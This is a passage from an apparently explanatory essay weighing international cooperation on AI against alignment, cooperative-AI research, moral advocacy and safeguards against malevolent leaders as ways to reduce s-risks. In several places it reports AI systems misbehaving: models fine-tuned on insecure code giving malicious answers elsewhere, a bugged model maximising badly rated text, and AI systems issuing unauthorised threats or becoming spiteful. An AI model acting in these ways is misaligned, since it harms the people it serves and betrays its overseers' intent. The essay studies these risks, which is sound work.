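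According to DiGiovanni, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who are unsure of their moral views should put survival first, because survivors can reflect and choose better later. DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values have often already lost control, so survivors may be unable to make that choice. This weakens MacAskill's argument but doesn't make extinction attractive. Nearly every moral view counts the death of everyone alive as a catastrophe, and it would be reckless to accept a higher risk of it because of a difference of 0.1 percentage points between invented numbers. The calculation is more useful for choosing between measures that prevent extinction, since it favours those that also reduce suffering in the futures where humanity survives.

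### One power or several?

Clifton thinks that, at first sight, a unipolar outcome is better for avoiding conflict, because a single power, once dominant, would have nobody to fight. The struggle to become dominant could be very dangerous, however. He also doubts that the matter is so simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest. In 1964, for example, Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that having more great powers makes the world more stable, while Kenneth Waltz thought two were safer than many.

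A world with one power also has no outside check on cruelty. Suppose any ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being cruel enough to cause an s-risk at home. With one ruler, the whole future has a 5 per cent chance of being under cruel rule. With five equal and independent powers, the chance that at least one is cruel is about 23 per cent, but each controls only a fifth of the resources. On average, cruel rulers control 5 per cent of the future in both cases.

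Several powers are then better than one if they can bribe, shame or overthrow a cruel neighbour. But if defences are so strong that nobody can intervene, as Baumann feared, having several powers does not help the victims and adds the danger that the powers will threaten one another. The 5 per cent figure may also be too low for a single ruler who won power by being ruthless.

Cooperation could lead to a third arrangement, in which several states jointly control the most powerful systems. If all five powers had to approve a cruel policy and their characters were independent, the chance that all five were cruel would be about one in three million. Real governments influence one another, so the true chance would be much higher, but the protection could still be considerable, though only against deliberate cruelty. Any one member could also veto a rule against suffering caused by neglect, so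 joint control might prevent agential s-risks but leave incidental ones in place.

### How other measures compare

DiGiovanni distinguishes targeted approaches, which try to block a particular path to an s-risk, from broad ones, which try to improve conditions that matter in many futures. A targeted approach changes only a few things, so it is less likely to backfire, but it may achieve nothing if researchers have misunderstood the path. A broad approach can help in situations nobody has foreseen, though its effects are harder to follow. DiGiovanni counts coordination between AI companies as targeted and global cooperation as broad.

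The ratings below are rough judgements, partly based on his guide.

| Measure | How predictable are its effects? | How neglected is it? | How could it backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cooperation on AI | Fairly predictable for war and accidents, much less for s-risks | Not very, except by people concerned with s-risks | Oppressive enforcement, or a deal that ignores the victims |
| Technical work on cooperative AI | Researchers can test parts of it, but only on today's systems | Very | Better bargainers may also make better threats |
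| Alignment | Uncertain for s-risks | Less than cooperative AI | Near misses, or obedient tools for cruel leaders |
| Moral advocacy | Hard to predict over long periods | Fairly | Opponents push back, or people create more beings that can suffer |
| Safeguards against malevolent leaders | Somewhat predictable, because people are more familiar than AI | Fairly | Politicians could misuse the label against rivals |

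Alignment research is less clearly good for reducing s-risks than for preventing extinction. Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could either cause s-risks or prevent them, and that some safety work would help against both extinction and s-risks. But an AI with almost the right goals might be worse than one with unrelated goals, a danger known as a near miss. For example, an AI that cares about conscious minds but misunderstands happiness could fill the universe with miserable ones. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. Because of such dangers, he doubts that more alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. This makes it somewhat less certain that cooperation would reduce s-risks by gaining time for alignment research.

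Moral advocacy can cancel itself out. Groups campaigning for and against space settlement, for example, may both spend a great deal and change nothing. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings may also lead them to create more of those beings, some of whom would have miserable lives. DiGiovanni prefers careful discussion that people with different values would welcome. He suspects that malevolent humans may be easier to guard against than AI because their behaviour is easier to model. Stronger security and internal checks at AI companies would help, and companies could introduce them without waiting for a treaty.

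Cooperative AI is the most direct technical alternative to diplomacy, and its researchers can learn from failure quickly. For example, a paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, in as many as half of cases. The center's researchers then helped develop a way to reduce the effect, which is to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour during training and leave out the request afterwards. Governments can't rerun a treaty to see what would have happened without it. But results from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones.

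In 2013, Tomasik ranked technical research such as MIRI's above work for international cooperation. He noted that world peace is a popular goal, so he did not expect to find many easy opportunities that others had missed. He still recommended cooperation to donors who didn't want to fund MIRI, and he thought nuclear non-proliferation was short of money even compared with charities that fight poverty. In *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, Tomasik (2015) still described slowing the arms race as a worthwhile aim for people who want to reduce suffering, alongside better social institutions and more work in social science. His 2013 comparison may be out of date, because MIRI itself has since drafted a treaty.

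The Center on Long-Term Risk has also favored technical work. Its 2025 review on LessWrong describes unpublished experiments on whether training AI systems in games where one side's gain is the other's loss makes them spiteful. Its staff are drafting policies for AI companies that would make future systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. They also study how such efforts might backfire, and the center planned to hire one researcher for that work in 2026.

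The center was trying to raise $400,000 for its 2026 plans. The Trump administration requested more than a thousand times as much for the agency that enforces export controls. A small donation can therefore make a visible difference to the center, but not to a foreign ministry. This favours technical work for most individuals who want to prevent s-risks. This reasoning applies less to a diplomat who could get an AI system's unauthorised threats included in the definition of an "incident", because that would cost almost nothing and hardly anyone else is trying.

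### Can anyone predict such distant effects?

A sceptic could reject the whole comparison. A treaty that delayed advanced AI by two years would change which companies led, who was in office when the technology arrived and much else, and any of these changes might matter more for s-risks than the treaty's intended effects. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Assuming that the treaty is equally likely to do good or harm doesn't solve it, because those odds would be as arbitrary as any others.

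DiGiovanni answers that some states of the world, once reached, last for a very long time. If AI is about to lock in one of two such states, people only have to predict what will make the better one more likely in the next few years or decades, without foreseeing the following million years in detail. They could ask, for example, whether a treaty would make it less likely that the first superintelligent systems belong to governments at war. They would still have to judge which state is better, which he concedes could be very hard. They would also have to be right that lock-in is coming, because otherwise later events could undo whatever they achieved.

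He also suggests helping future people to reduce s-risks when they know more, for instance by recording what researchers have learned about the risk factors. This requires less foresight about AI, but someone still has to judge which knowledge and institutions will help those people and which a cruel government could use.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which DiGiovanni wrote with Sylvester Kollin, Clifton and Nicolas Macé, suggests that people could instead set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In one version, they ignore every individual for whom they can't tell which option is better. A flaw of the method is that it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The authors argue that people who use it can still avoid being exploited, and conclude that it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

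Cooperation over AI could still do well by this standard. A treaty that made war and serious accidents less likely would help people alive today, though it might also delay new medicines. But a donor who reasoned this way would have to compare cooperation with other ways of helping in the near term, such as treating disease or improving conditions on farms, and s-risks would play no part in the decision.
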